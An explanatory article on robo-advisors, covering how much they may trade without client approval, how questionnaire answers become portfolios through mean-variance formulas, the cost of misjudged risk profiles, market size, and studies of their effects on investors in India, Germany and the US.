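# What robo-advisors show about AI that advises and AI that acts

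## What a robo-advisor is and how much it may decide alone

A robo-advisor is an automated online service that recommends or manages an investment portfolio (all the investments a person holds). The client answers a questionnaire about goals, income and attitude to risk, and an algorithm uses the answers to choose a mix of investments. Many of these services then buy the investments and manage them for years. Robo-advisors usually charge less than human advisors and accept clients with smaller sums, and by 2025 they managed close to two trillion dollars, according to *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026).

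Some robo-advisors make recommendations and wait for the client to act, while others trade in the client's account without asking. Both kinds have handled real savings for more than a decade, so their record is useful for understanding AI systems that are now moving from giving advice to taking action.

### From questionnaire to rebalancing

Suppose a 35-year-old teacher wants to invest $10,000 for the long term and opens an Automated Investing Account with Wealthfront, a Californian robo-advisor, on the terms in its *Client Relationship Summary* (2025). The minimum to open this account is $500.

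The client first fills in a profile covering her financial situation, her investing experience and how long she expects to keep the money invested. From her answers, the software estimates her risk tolerance, which is how much loss and uncertainty she can afford and is willing to accept for the chance of a higher return. It then proposes an asset allocation, the division of her money among broad classes of investment. Shares, which are part-ownership of companies, tend to earn more over long periods but lose more value in bad years. Bonds, which are loans to governments or companies, are usually steadier. A client with a high risk tolerance gets more shares.

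The teacher will probably never own shares in a company directly. Wealthfront picks a fund for each asset class, which pools many investors' money and holds a large number of investments. Most of the funds it picks are exchange-traded funds, or ETFs, which people buy and sell on a stock exchange like shares. The firm periodically reviews more than 1,000 ETFs, and a client's plan may contain just one for each class.

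Suppose the plan puts 70% in shares and 30% in bonds, and the teacher accepts it and deposits her money. The software buys as many whole units of each fund as it can. It puts the remainder, along with a reserve for about six months of fees, in a money market fund, which works much like cash. Wealthfront's annual advisory fee for managing the account is 0.25% of its value, or about $2.05 a month on $10,000. The ETFs also have their own running costs, and Wealthfront receives none of that money.

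If shares then rise by 20% while bonds stay flat, her $7,000 in share funds becomes $8,400 and the account is worth $11,400. Shares now make up about 74% of it, so her portfolio is riskier than the one she agreed to, even though she has done nothing. To get back to 70%, the software sells $420 of the share funds and uses the money to buy bond funds. Trading to return a portfolio to its target mix after prices have moved is called rebalancing.

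Nobody asks the teacher about the $420. Under Wealthfront's (2025) client agreement, she authorises the firm to trade "without consultation with the Client" and "at the Client's risk". She can change her risk profile, withdraw money or close the account whenever she likes, but she cannot order the firm to buy or sell a particular fund at a particular time. She may ask for a different allocation from the recommended one, but under the agreement this is only a suggestion to the firm, which keeps full discretion over the allocation and makes its decisions through software.

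### Levels of authority

The term "robo-advisor" began with services that recommended a portfolio and left the client to buy it. Many services now make some decisions for the client, which is why Rühr, Streich and colleagues doubt that the term still fits. Their 2019 paper, *A Classification of Decision Automation and Delegation in Digital Investment Management Systems*, sorts 30 services from the United States, Europe and Australia by who makes each decision. Two of the co-authors ran a representative investor's profile through the services and questioned staff where a website left gaps. Clients handed over rebalancing completely in 63% of the services, and another 10% offered no rebalancing.

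Regulators have long assumed that robo-advisors trade for their clients. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in its *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisors that in most cases the service collects the client's answers and then "creates and manages" a portfolio. The National Law Review reported that the SEC staff's 2017 guidance focused on firms that provide discretionary management through online algorithms.

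Robo-advisors differ in how much they may do without the client's approval. The Texas State Securities Board (2019) simplifies this for investors to a choice between letting the platform trade automatically and withholding that authority, but real services fall into more than two categories.

At the bottom of the scale, the machine only recommends. Online Advice, a service from Edelman Financial Engines, a US firm that works largely through employers' retirement plans, tells savers which funds to buy and sell. According to the firm's *Part 2A of Form ADV* (2026), a disclosure document, no trade happens unless the saver starts it. The firm does not actively monitor these accounts or send unsolicited recommendations, so savers must log in to get advice. The fund company Vanguard offers workplace savers a version of the same firm's advice. According to Vanguard's *Advice and Managed Accounts*,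 savers who make the changes themselves pay no fee, while those who want the portfolio managed for them pay a percentage of their assets, which also covers contact with human advisors.

A robo-advisor with slightly more authority prepares the trade for the client to approve. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, by D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, describes a tool that a large Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. It reads a client's existing shareholdings, calculates better proportions and draws up the orders, all of which the client can then execute with a single click. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* examines a gentler version in French workplace savings plans. When an employee's portfolio drifts too far from its target, the robo-advisor sends an alert, which the employee can follow or ignore. That study included more than 18,000 subscribers across 770 firms,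 according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* Even Wealthfront requires approval in its Stock Investing Account, where the client chooses the securities (tradable investments such as shares and funds) and must consent to any transaction that Wealthfront recommends.

All of these are advice-only services: a recommendation takes effect only if the client approves it, and silence leaves the portfolio as it was.

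Under default execution, the software carries out its recommendation unless the client steps in. Wealthfront's Automated Savings feature works this way, though it transfers cash rather than choosing investments. The client names an account to watch and sets a maximum balance. When the balance exceeds the maximum by $100 or more, the software schedules a transfer of the excess and emails the client, who has at least 24 hours to cancel. The clearest example for portfolio choices is an investment experiment in which Lambrecht and colleagues gave some participants an algorithm that only advised and others one that invested for them unless they overruled it.

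Discretionary management is at the top of the scale: the client authorises a firm in advance to trade without asking each time. The teacher's account is one example, and Professional Management, which Edelman Financial Engines runs alongside Online Advice, is another. In that service, the firm sets a target for the saver's retirement account and trades towards it, using only the funds on the employer's menu. Some employers appoint the manager by default, enrolling staff automatically and leaving them free to opt out. Once appointed, the manager trades under standing permission. If an employee never responds, the firm still builds a portfolio, partly on assumptions such as a risk tolerance inferred from age and expected retirement date.

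One service can sit at different levels for different decisions. The teacher approved her plan but has no say in the trades that maintain it. Just over half of the services that Rühr and colleagues examined follow roughly this pattern, in which the client can adjust the risk profile and the software then builds and maintains the portfolio. This division makes some sense, because questionnaires measure a person's attitude to risk only crudely, so the client has something to add when the risk profile is set. Rebalancing, however, demands constant attention that few clients want to give.

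### Authority and scope

The teacher's software has full authority, but this is less alarming than it sounds because the software can choose only from a short list of broad funds. It cannot put her savings into a single biotech company or bet on next week's oil price. The range of actions open to a machine is its scope, which can be narrow even when its authority is high, or wide when its authority is low.

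| System | Authority | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers questions about investing | None: the user makes every trade | Wide: it can discuss any security |
| Online Advice from Edelman Financial Engines | Low: it recommends | Narrow: mainly the funds in the employer's plan |
| Automated Investing Account at Wealthfront | High: it trades under standing permission | Narrow: investments that the firm has selected |
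| AI trading agent | High: it may trade alone | Wide: potentially any security on a trading platform |

An AI trading agent is a system built on a language model that can place orders in a client's account. The US brokerage Robinhood now offers accounts for such agents. These agents combine a chatbot's wide scope with a robo-advisor's authority to trade. Almost all the evidence on robo-advisors that trade alone comes from the systems in the row above, which choose from a short menu of options that limits how badly any single decision can turn out.

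In 80% of the services that Rühr and colleagues classified, people at the firm selected the funds on the menu, and in the remaining 20% an algorithm did. Clients never selected them. The researchers warn that a short list may keep the algorithm from finding the best portfolio, and that staff may favour funds from companies tied to their own. Both worries are fair, but the list also makes the service safer, since an algorithm that can only choose among diversified funds has little room for a spectacular mistake. The length of the list is only a rough guide to how much the software may decide, however. At Wealthfront, clients with at least $100,000 in a taxable account can opt to hold up to 1,000 individual US shares in place of one fund. The software still has little freedom, because the shares are meant to represent the US market as a whole.

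The best-known way of sorting robo-advisors leaves scope out. D'Acunto and Rossi (2020), in *Robo-Advising*, use four dimensions:

- Personalisation is how closely the advice fits the individual. Large US services typically sort clients into categories by income, time horizon and the like, and everyone in a category gets the same strategy.
- Involvement is whether the client approves each trade or only the initial plan. For services of the latter type the two economists prefer the name "robo-managers".
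- Discretion is the client's freedom to depart from what the algorithm proposes.
- Human interaction runs from none at all to a hybrid service, in which an algorithm manages the portfolio and a human advisor deals with the client.

Involvement and discretion together cover most of what authority means here, but whose discretion is meant varies between documents. D'Acunto and Rossi mean the client's, while contracts and the law mean the manager's, so a client with a "fully discretionary" account has very little discretion.

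### Origins

D'Acunto and Rossi count the target-date fund as the first and most primitive robo-advisor. It moves from shares towards bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches, and adjusts only for the investor's age. Financial Engines, the forerunner of Edelman Financial Engines, dates from 1997. The services that made the name familiar developed around 2008 to 2010. Wealthfront has been registered with the SEC as an adviser since 2008, according to a 2018 SEC order, and launched its present automated programme in December 2011. Of the 30 services in the 2019 classification, the oldest started in 2006 and three quarters started after 2010. Fisch, Turner and Labouré say robo-advisors dramatically changed the market for financial advice within ten years. There was demand for an alternative because human advisors were expensive, they spent most of their limited time on wealthier households,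 and some earned commissions on trades that did their clients no good.

### The client, the firm and the algorithm

The teacher and the firm want different things from her account, and the algorithm's target differs from both. The teacher wants enough money later in life and no disasters on the way. The firm wants revenue. Its fee grows with her balance, which gives it a reason to look after her, but it also earns money by lending out clients' securities and lending to clients against their portfolios. The algorithm optimizes for whatever target the firm sets, in this case the highest expected return for a measured level of risk.

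Alignment here means how closely the system's goal matches the client's interests. It can fail because the teacher's answers describe her inaccurately, so the software optimises for someone with different needs, or because the firm has skewed the target or the investments on offer to increase its own income.

Accountability determines who must explain, correct and pay when the system causes harm. Wealthfront accepts liability for losses directly caused by its negligence, bad faith or breach of the law. The teacher bears market losses. She has also promised to keep her profile accurate and up to date, so she may be partly responsible if her portfolio suits her badly. The firm also warns that errors in deploying its software could leave some accounts without rebalancing "for extended periods of time". Clients are unlikely to notice a missed trade because they don't know about individual trades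 in advance.

If the teacher had chosen an advice-only service, she would have to approve each recommendation before her money moved. She could reject a bad one, but she could also fail to act on a good one because she was busy or frightened by a falling market. D'Acunto and Rossi describe much the same trade-off, in which investors either keep control, which takes attention, or let an algorithm make the decisions for them. Researchers can partly measure which arrangement leaves people better off, and they have already measured a good deal. It is harder to say what happens to alignment and accountability when the algorithm can act without the client's approval.

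## How a client's answers become a portfolio

A robo-advisor with permission to trade may rely for years on answers the client gave in a few minutes. If those answers lead to a portfolio that is too risky for the teacher, rebalancing won't fix it, because every trade moves her portfolio back toward the same wrong target.

### Questions, scores and model portfolios

The research company Morningstar (2025) reviewed 16 US robo-advisors and found that some ask a handful of questions and others more than a dozen. The questions usually concern the client's willingness to take risk: her experience of investing, her feelings about losses and how likely she is to sell when prices fall. Her ability to take risk, or risk capacity, depends on how wealthy she is and when she needs the money. Betterment's questionnaire is mostly about capacity, E-Trade's leaves it out, and Wealthfront's covers both willingness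 and capacity.

The firm converts the answers into a score and matches each score to a ready-made portfolio. Wealthfront's 20 possible scores run from 0.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5 (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, *Personalized Robo-Advising*, 2019). Schwab has 12 risk profiles, Fidelity Go eight and E-Trade six.

Most model portfolios keep a fixed split between shares and bonds until the client changes her profile. A few services instead use a glide path, which moves her money towards bonds over time, as a target-date fund does. Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services places each client on one of five glide paths, according to *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, and its algorithm reviews her holdings every quarter.

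The last step is to set a rule for when to rebalance. Typically the software trades once a major asset class has drifted from its target by a set amount, such as five percentage points. Under a five-point rule, the teacher's drift from 70% to 74% in shares would not trigger a trade. Starting from 70%, her shares would have to gain about 29% to trigger one if the value of her bonds didn't change.

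### The formula behind the target

Most robo-advisors choose portfolios by mean-variance analysis, a method that Harry Markowitz published in 1952. It weighs a portfolio's expected return against its variance, a measure of how widely the returns scatter. In the simplest case, the client divides her money between one risky investment, such as a broad share fund, and one safe one. The best share to put in the risky investment is:

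w* = (μ − r)/(γσ²)

- w* is the share of the portfolio in risky assets.
- μ is the expected yearly return on those assets.
- r is the return on the safe investment, so μ − r is the extra return that the client expects for taking risk (the excess return).
- σ is the volatility of the risky assets, meaning the standard deviation of their yearly returns, and σ² is their variance.
- γ is the client's risk aversion. The higher it is, the more she dislikes variance.

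The formula comes from a simple trade-off. If the client puts a share w in risky assets, her expected return is r + w(μ − r) and her variance is w²σ². The portfolio is then worth this much to her:

r + w(μ − r) − (γ/2)w²σ²

This is her certainty equivalent, the sure return that she values as much as the risky portfolio. Each extra percentage point in shares adds the same amount to her expected return, but the penalty for risk grows with the square of w. Beyond w*, each extra point adds more to the penalty than to her expected return.

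Suppose shares have an excess return of 5% a year and a volatility of 16%. A client with a γ of 3 should hold 0.05/(3 × 0.0256), or about 65%, in shares. With a γ of 6, she should hold about 33%.

### What a wrong profile costs

Hardly anyone knows their own γ, so the firm has to infer it. Suppose the teacher's true value is 6 and the questionnaire records 3. She gets 65% in shares when she should have 33%, and her yearly loss in certainty equivalent is:

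(γ/2)σ²(w − w*)² = 3 × 0.0256 × (0.65 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.8%

The γ here is her true value, and the 0.8% comes from the unrounded shares. On $10,000, the wrong profile costs the teacher about $81 a year. That is about three times the $25 she would pay at 0.25%, the median advisory fee among the services that Morningstar reviewed. Fidelity Go charges between nothing and 0.35%, according to NerdWallet's 2026 list, *Best Robo-Advisors*.

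It also cancels her entire gain from holding risky assets. At the correct 33%, her certainty equivalent is 0.8 percentage points above the safe rate, so losing 0.8 points leaves her no better off than with all her money in the safe investment, and the fee then makes her worse off. In this model, anyone who holds twice their best share of risky assets loses the whole gain.

The teacher would not see this loss on her account statement. Her average return is higher at 65% than at 33%, but she loses peace of mind, or money she can't spare in a bad year. After a good decade, she might well recommend the service to her friends.

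The loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors cost little. Holding ten percentage points too much in shares would cost the client less than 0.1% a year. This makes it less worrying that some services offer only five or six model portfolios. If the share allocations in those portfolios are 20 points apart, rounding a client to the nearest one puts her at most ten points off. She loses much more if the service puts her at the wrong end of the range.

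The target also depends on the firm's forecasts, so two firms that agree about the client could still recommend very different portfolios. For a client with a γ of 3, a forecast excess return of 3% gives a target of 39% in shares, while a forecast of 6% gives 78%.

### The same client at different firms

In practice, the recommendations differ a great deal. ThinkAdvisor's *Robo Portfolios Vary Widely for Same Client Profile* (2023) describes a test in which Morningstar filled out seven US robo-advisors' questionnaires as two invented investors. Investor A was 30, earned $80,000 and wanted $50,000 for a house deposit in seven years. Investor B was 40, earned $100,000 and wanted $1 million for retirement in 25 years. Both had moderate risk tolerance.

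Merrill recommended that A hold 91% in shares, while E-Trade recommended 44%. SigFig recommended 87% for B, and E-Trade again recommended 44%. Four of the seven firms gave both investors the same portfolio, although B could wait 18 years longer for the money. Morningstar's Amy Arnott guessed that these firms put more weight on risk tolerance than on time horizon.

If 44% in shares is right for A, holding 91% lowers A's certainty-equivalent return by about 1.3 percentage points a year, on the assumptions above. The figure is rough because the formula treats everything outside shares as safe, whereas these portfolios hold bonds. Still, A's choice of firm probably matters more than the fee.

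Some of the disagreement may come from the goal. A has $10,000 and plans to add $250 a month, so reaching $50,000 in seven years requires a return of a little over 10% a year. An algorithm that prioritises the target will put a lot of the money into shares, while one that prioritises the deadline will put in little. Morningstar criticises Merrill for relying too much on how well funded a goal is, and for sometimes recommending risky portfolios even when the goal is close and the client has saved enough.

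Morningstar's test was small, with two investors and seven firms. Its study covered 20 robo-advisors, but only seven let people answer the questions without registering. An older test by Better Finance (2018), a European investors' association, was more favourable to the industry. The association put a "millennial" and a "baby-boomer" through the questionnaires of several platforms and judged the advice sufficiently personalised, much as it assumed a traditional advisor's would be.

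That may be a low standard, because Foerster and colleagues found that clients' characteristics accounted for only 12% of the differences in traditional advisors' advice (cited in Scherer and Lehner, 2022, *Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor*).

### Which answers count

Scherer and Lehner's own study is far larger than either of these tests. In June 2021 they used a computer program to fill in the questionnaires of 16 German robo-advisors repeatedly with different answers, which produced about 243,000 client profiles, each with a recommended portfolio. For each firm, they fitted a statistical model that predicted the portfolio's share in risky assets from the answers. To measure how much each question mattered, they scrambled the answers to that question alone and checked how much worse the predictions became.

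The robo-advisors do at least respond to clients' answers, which on average explained about 82% of the differences in the recommended share of stocks. At 12 of the 16 firms, the most important answer was about risk aversion. At three it was about investing experience, which EU rules require firms to ask about but which has little basis in portfolio theory. At the remaining firm it was the client's goal. Clients with longer horizons tended to get more stocks, while wealth hardly mattered.

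Many of the questions made no difference to the recommended portfolio. Whitebox, Ginmon and Solidvest based the recommendation entirely on risk aversion, although Ginmon and Solidvest each collected eight pieces of information. Scherer and Lehner estimate that at Scalable Capital, the largest firm in the sample, moving from the lowest acceptable level of fluctuation to the highest raises the share of risky assets in a client's portfolio by more than 50 percentage points. Moving from the shortest investment horizon to the longest raises it by only about 1.4 points.

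Twelve firms offered ten portfolios or fewer, and Solidvest offered three. As Scherer and Lehner put it, "Existing Robo-advice comes in a tin." The portfolios on offer also differ so much between firms that in most cases two robo-advisors could not recommend similar ones. Extreme portfolios were rare, which the researchers see as protection against lawsuits.

Scherer and Lehner found a different pattern at one of the largest US robo-advisors. In *What Drives Robo-Advice?*, they tried 151,200 combinations of answers and found that the goal and the time horizon dominated the recommendation. Lambrecht and colleagues mention this result as a limit on their own experiment, in which the algorithm used each investor's measured risk preferences. They say their findings concern an ideal robo-advisor and may not apply to every commercial one.

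The client therefore cannot tell which of her answers deserve careful thought. At most of the German firms, the answer that counts most is about her attitude to risk, which questionnaires measure crudely.

### How often to ask again

Even accurate answers go out of date, because the client may lose her job, have a child or get older. Asking her more often would help, but her answers also depend on her mood, which may depend on what the market has just done. Capponi and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem.

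In the model, the client's true risk aversion changes with her age, with the state of the economy and with random events in her own life. The software can adjust for age and the economy without her help. It learns about personal events only when she is in contact, which happens at regular intervals, and what she reports then is coloured by recent returns:

reported γ = true γ × e^(−β × surprise)

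The surprise is the average amount by which monthly market returns have exceeded expectations since the last contact, and β measures how strongly the client reacts to it. After a few months of lower returns than expected, the surprise is negative, so she reports more risk aversion than she really has.

If the firm waits longer before asking the client again, the good and bad months partly cancel out, so her answer is less biased. But her life is also more likely to have changed while the software is still using the old profile. Capponi and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the combined error and prove that one interval minimises it. The firm should stay in constant contact with a client who never reacts to the market, and never ask again if a client's circumstances never change. For everyone else the best interval is in between, and it gets longer as the market becomes more volatile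 or the client reacts to it more strongly.

The paper's illustrations use a market volatility of 20% a year, a β of 4 and a 5% chance each month of a personal shock that could easily halve γ or raise it by half. With these values, the formula gives an average error in the client's risk tolerance of about 18% with monthly contact, 12% with contact every four months and 18% again with yearly contact. The values describe an imaginary client, so the results are not a schedule for contacting real ones. The model also assumes that the client can state her risk aversion as a number, so it leaves out any error the questionnaire introduces.

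Some firms discourage frequent revision. Wealthfront lets clients change their risk score once a month, and in a statement that Capponi and colleagues quote, it encourages those who attempt more than three changes in a year to try another investment manager. But Betterment and Fidelity Go prompt clients to retake the questionnaire at least once a year.

Deciding which changes of mind to respect is harder. The model treats a client's new caution as a real change if a recession caused it, and as a bias if last month's losses did. Both look the same to the firm, since in each case the client asks for fewer shares after a fall. Capponi and colleagues also show that cutting shares in a recession usually lowers the portfolio's Sharpe ratio (its excess return per unit of volatility), because the expected reward for taking risk is unusually high then. They suggest holding the mix steady through the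 business cycle as a compromise. That may well be good investing, but it means going against the client's wishes in a recession, when their own model treats her caution as genuine.

### What a simple objective leaves out

Robo-advisors may not be easy to align, even if their objective is simple, fixed and known.

Scherer and Lehner worked out how 16 firms weigh their clients' answers using only a program and the firms' websites, and at a few firms they could predict the recommendation perfectly. If an outsider finds a mistake in how a firm weighs answers, the firm can correct it for every client at once. But some firms give outsiders much less information. Morningstar found that UBS did not disclose even the basic asset allocation of its five digital portfolios.

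A rule that anyone can check may still give the wrong result for a particular person. When the questionnaire wrongly records the teacher's γ as 3, the software works as designed but still gives her the wrong portfolio. An auditor could read every line of the code without finding a fault, because the error is in the input.

The formula also doesn't specify what counts as the client's wealth. Robo-advisors often count only the account they manage, but most people's largest asset is their future earnings, which economists call human capital. None of the 16 German firms collected enough information to assess a client's human capital or to draw up a household's balance sheet.

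Suppose the teacher has a secure public job, and her future salary makes up 90% of her total wealth and is about as safe as a government bond. With a γ of 6, she should have about 33% of her total wealth in shares. Her savings are only 10% of the total, so she would fall short even if she put all of them in shares. If the firm applies the same formula to her account alone, it puts 33% of the account in shares and 67% in safe assets.

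Scherer and Lehner, who use a similar example, think firms knowingly leave human capital out. A cautious client would be baffled by a portfolio entirely of shares, and the firm might have to defend it in court after a crash. Another, practical objection is that the teacher can't sell next year's salary to pay for a new roof.

Debts can matter even more. A client who pays off a credit card charging 20% interest gets a guaranteed 20% return, which no sensible portfolio of funds can offer. A robo-advisor with no information about the debt will invest her money anyway.

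Taxes are a smaller problem. In taxable accounts, US robo-advisors often use municipal (local government) bonds, whose interest is usually free of federal income tax. These bonds tend to pay less than comparable taxable ones, so they mainly suit people in high tax brackets. Morningstar found that clients with taxable accounts almost always get them regardless of their bracket.

Firms can fill some of these gaps. Several let clients link accounts held elsewhere, and Vanguard Digital Advisor now factors in employment income and a spouse's accounts. But every addition makes the system more complicated. To include the teacher's future earnings, a firm would have to make assumptions about her career and wage growth, and she would find it much harder to tell whether the resulting portfolio was right for her.

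## Who signs up, who declines and what changes in their portfolios

These design choices matter only to people who sign up, and most investors haven't. Estimates of how many people have signed up and how much they have invested differ several-fold because they measure different things.

### The market in 2026

US robo-advisors held between $634 billion and $754 billion in 2024, according to estimates in Morningstar's *2025 Robo-Advisor Report* (2025). D'Acunto and colleagues quote an industry estimate of about $99 billion for 2016, so the money in these services grew six- to eightfold in about eight years. It is still only about 2% of Morningstar's $36.8 trillion figure for the US retail market. The comparison is loose because the larger figure covers only investors with $100,000 to $5 million, and many clients of robo-advisors have less. Lambrecht and colleagues give a far higher total of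 nearly $2 trillion, probably because it covers more countries and more kinds of service.

Start-ups invented robo-advisors, but Morningstar finds that established companies now dominate the business. Vanguard, Fidelity and Schwab all run robo-advisors. Betterment calls itself the largest independent digital financial advisor, but its *How the "largest independent digital financial advisor" is determined* (2026) counts a firm as independent only if it doesn't create the funds it distributes. That excludes Vanguard, whose robo-advisor buys Vanguard funds.

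Company totals can also mislead because they can include cash that isn't invested in a portfolio. *Wealthfront Adds $532 Million in September Net Deposits* (Lambe, 2026) reports that Wealthfront had $100.5 billion on its platform at the end of September 2026, 9% more than a year earlier. In June, $54.3 billion of its $99.1 billion total was in investment accounts and $44.8 billion was in cash accounts, which work like savings accounts (Wealthfront, 2026). The investment total had grown by a third in a year, while the cash total had shrunk slightly. The firm had 1.49 million clients with money in their accounts, compared with about 171,000 clients in 2017.

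Wealthsimple (2026), a Canadian firm, reported 3.8 million clients and $169.2 billion in assets for the third quarter of 2026. Those figures cover the whole company, which also offers everyday bank accounts, so they don't show how much money its software manages.

Surveys of investors differ even more. YouGov found that about one in ten American do-it-yourself investors have some of their money with a robo-advisor. A 2025 survey of 5,038 investors with at least $100,000 found that one in five did, according to Money Management's *Robo-advice gaining traction among young investors*. But the software vendor Avaloq found only 6% among affluent and very rich clients worldwide, according to Baxter's *AI 'trust gap' causing uptake of robo-advisers to remain limited*.

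The respondents differ, which explains some of this. In the survey of 5,038 investors, use of robo-advice fell sharply with age, from 55% of Generation Z to 42% of millennials and 24% of Generation X. But members of Generation Z who already have $100,000 to invest are unusual, so the 55% is a poor guide to their generation as a whole. Respondents may also disagree about what counts as robo-advice.

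None of these figures is a share of the whole population. Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025) found in *Investors in the United States*, written for the education foundation of FINRA, which oversees US brokers, that only 34% of US adults own investments outside retirement accounts. Among adults under 35, the age group keenest on robo-advice, the share fell from 32% in 2021 to 26% in 2024.

About a fifth of Americans who sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI, according to a Gallup poll that Morga (2026) describes in *Some US Adults Are Using AI For Financial Guidance*. The question was about AI in general, not robo-advisors specifically.

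Take-up can be very low even when the service is offered at work. In the French workplace savings plans, about 2% of the employees who could use the robo-advisor subscribed (14,635 of 646,884).

### Why several banks gave up

J.P. Morgan closed its robo-advisor in December 2023. Four months later Goldman Sachs sold its own, Marcus Invest, to Betterment. Morgan Stanley bought the broker E-Trade in 2020, dropped its own robo-advisor and kept E-Trade's, which had the better-known brand. The asset manager BlackRock bought FutureAdvisor in 2015 and sold FutureAdvisor's consumer business eight years later. UBS agreed to buy Wealthfront but called off the deal in September 2022.

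Morningstar attributes the closure of J.P. Morgan's service to weak demand and says many other services grew more slowly than they had expected. Slow growth hurts these firms because each client brings in little revenue. In June 2026, Wealthfront's investment accounts held an average of about $36,000 per client, counting clients who hold only cash. The firm earns about 0.22% a year on this money (Sanders, 2026, *Wealthfront Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*), or about $80 per client, which the cost of a few long phone calls could use up.

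A percentage fee brings in very little from smaller accounts. Morningstar estimates that the average account at Acorns, a service for people who save in small amounts, holds $1,425. A 0.25% fee on that would bring in $3.56 a year. Acorns instead charges at least $3 a month, which makes sense for the firm but takes at least 2.5% of the average account every year.

The surviving firms tend to have income from outside portfolio management. Sanders reports that Wealthfront made $61.8 million from cash accounts and $28.8 million from investment accounts in the quarter to July 2026, so managing portfolios brought in about a third of its revenue. Fidelity manages accounts of up to $25,000 for free, and can hope that some of these clients will want more expensive services later.

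A bank with human advisors has a further problem, because its own cheap robo-advisor competes with them. Traditional advisors typically charge 1% a year. If a client with $100,000 moves to the bank's robo-advisor at 0.25%, the bank's yearly fee drops from $1,000 to $250. The robo-advisor would still be worthwhile if it attracted enough new clients, but with weak demand the bank could easily lose money on it.

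Most of the remaining robo-advisors now offer some human advice, and Morningstar found only one that still offers none. Human advice seems to help them keep clients.

### Why before-and-after gains can mislead

Clients often have better portfolios after joining a robo-advisor. This doesn't prove that the service caused the improvement, because clients choose whether and when to join.

Suppose the teacher has a colleague who owns shares in three companies. He reads a book about investing, decides that three is too few and joins a robo-advisor the same week. His portfolio soon looks much better, but without the robo-advisor he might have bought an index fund, which holds all the shares in a market index. Chance can also make a robo-advisor look more effective than it is. An investor who joins after a terrible year will probably do better the next year whatever he does, because terrible years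 are unusual.

Researchers can compare each client with his own earlier self. This removes any lasting differences between people who join and people who don't, such as education or temperament. But it doesn't remove the effect of the book, because the colleague read it just before he joined. For that, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who didn't join, so that they can calculate a difference in differences:

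effect = (change among users) − (change in the comparison group)

Suppose the volatility of users' portfolios falls from 30% to 22% after they join, while in the comparison group it falls from 30% to 27%. We can attribute five of the eight percentage points to the service, but only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

### Indian investors with too few stocks

D'Acunto and colleagues used both methods to study the Indian brokerage's one-click tool. The tool adjusts a client's existing holdings and can add stocks from a list of up to 15 that the broker selects.

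Users of the tool were much like non-users in age, gender and trading experience. But they already had more money with the broker, traded more and earned better returns for the risk they took.

The tool's effect depended on how many stocks a user held beforehand. Among users with fewer than five, portfolios became more diversified and less volatile, and returns improved relative to the market. Among users with more than ten, portfolios hardly became more diversified. These users traded more, which incurs fees, and on average performed no better.

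This is roughly what portfolio theory predicts. If an investor holds n stocks in equal amounts, each with volatility σ, and every pair has the same correlation ρ (a measure of how closely two stocks move together), the variance of the portfolio is:

σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

If σ is 40% and ρ is 0.25, a portfolio of three stocks has a volatility of about 28%. With 12 stocks it is about 22%, and with 30 about 21%. The first nine extra stocks remove about six percentage points of volatility, and the next 18 remove little more than one. Adding more stocks can't reduce volatility below 20%, because that part of the risk comes from movements that all the stocks share.

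Users who already had ten or more stocks ended up with fewer. The researchers suspect that the algorithm would have recommended betting against some of the stocks if the tool allowed it, and recommended selling them completely instead.

The tool also reduced three well-known bad habits in all groups, though it didn't eliminate them. Investors tend to sell winners too readily and hold on to losers, which economists call the disposition effect. They also chase stocks that have recently risen, and they trade the best and worst performers in their portfolio more than the ones in the middle. Some of the improvement is automatic, since trades that the algorithm chooses should be free of these habits.

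To deal with selection, the researchers used the broker's records of phone calls that human advisors made on certain days to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients whom advisors tried to reach the same day but who didn't pick up. The advisors may well have chosen whom to call, but they chose both groups. The results largely matched those from the simple before-and-after comparison.

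This design deals well with timing, because the broker decided when to call, but it doesn't remove selection completely. Clients in the first group had answered the phone and agreed to try the tool, while those who answered and said no are in neither group. If the people who agreed were already thinking about reorganising their portfolios, they would have made some of the changes attributed to the tool anyway. Comparing everyone who answered with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, though it would make the effect harder to detect, since many of those who answered never used the tool.

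### German and American clients

In *Robo-Advisers and Investor Behavior* (2020), Loos, Previtero and colleagues studied clients of a German bank who joined its robo-advisor. After joining, the clients took more risk and held more diversified portfolios with more index funds. They also invested less heavily in their home country and chased trends less.

Similar changes appeared in the money that clients kept outside the robo-advisor. The researchers suggest that clients learned from the service and copied it. That may well be right, but someone who was already persuaded that index funds are a good idea may both join a robo-advisor and buy index funds for himself. Comparing clients before and after they joined can't show which explanation is correct.

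*The Diversification and Welfare Effects of Robo-Advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) examined people who had managed their own investments before joining Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services, a hybrid service. The service moved them out of individual shares and actively managed funds, whose managers try to beat the market, and into cheap index funds. It also spread their money across more countries. Their returns improved relative to their risk, mainly because the risk fell.

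Selection is less of a concern for some of these results. When a service manages a client's portfolio and replaces shares with index funds, we know without a comparison group that the service made the trade. It is less clear what the client would have done otherwise, or whether someone who declined to join would have gained as much. Clients could also talk to human advisors, so the gains may not all come from the algorithm.

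Rossi and Utkus used machine learning and found that the clients who gained most were people with little investing experience, people who held a lot of cash and people who had traded a lot. This fits the Indian results, because a service that gives everyone a sensible, diversified portfolio will most help the people whose portfolios were furthest from one.

The fourth study, *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024), uses a decision by the firm, which avoids the problem of clients choosing the timing. In 2015 Wealthfront cut its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500. The study compares people whom the old minimum had kept out with wealthier people who could always have joined. A general rise in enthusiasm for robo-advisors would have increased sign-ups among wealthier people too, so the comparison separates the effect of the lower minimum from that rise.

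Middle-class investors joined in much greater numbers after the cut in the minimum, but the poor did not. The old minimum had clearly been keeping some people out. The bigger obstacle for poorer households is probably that they have little or nothing to invest. In 2024, according to Lin and colleagues, 14% of American investors had between $500 and $5,000 outside their retirement accounts and only 5% had less than $500, but two thirds of adults had no such investments.

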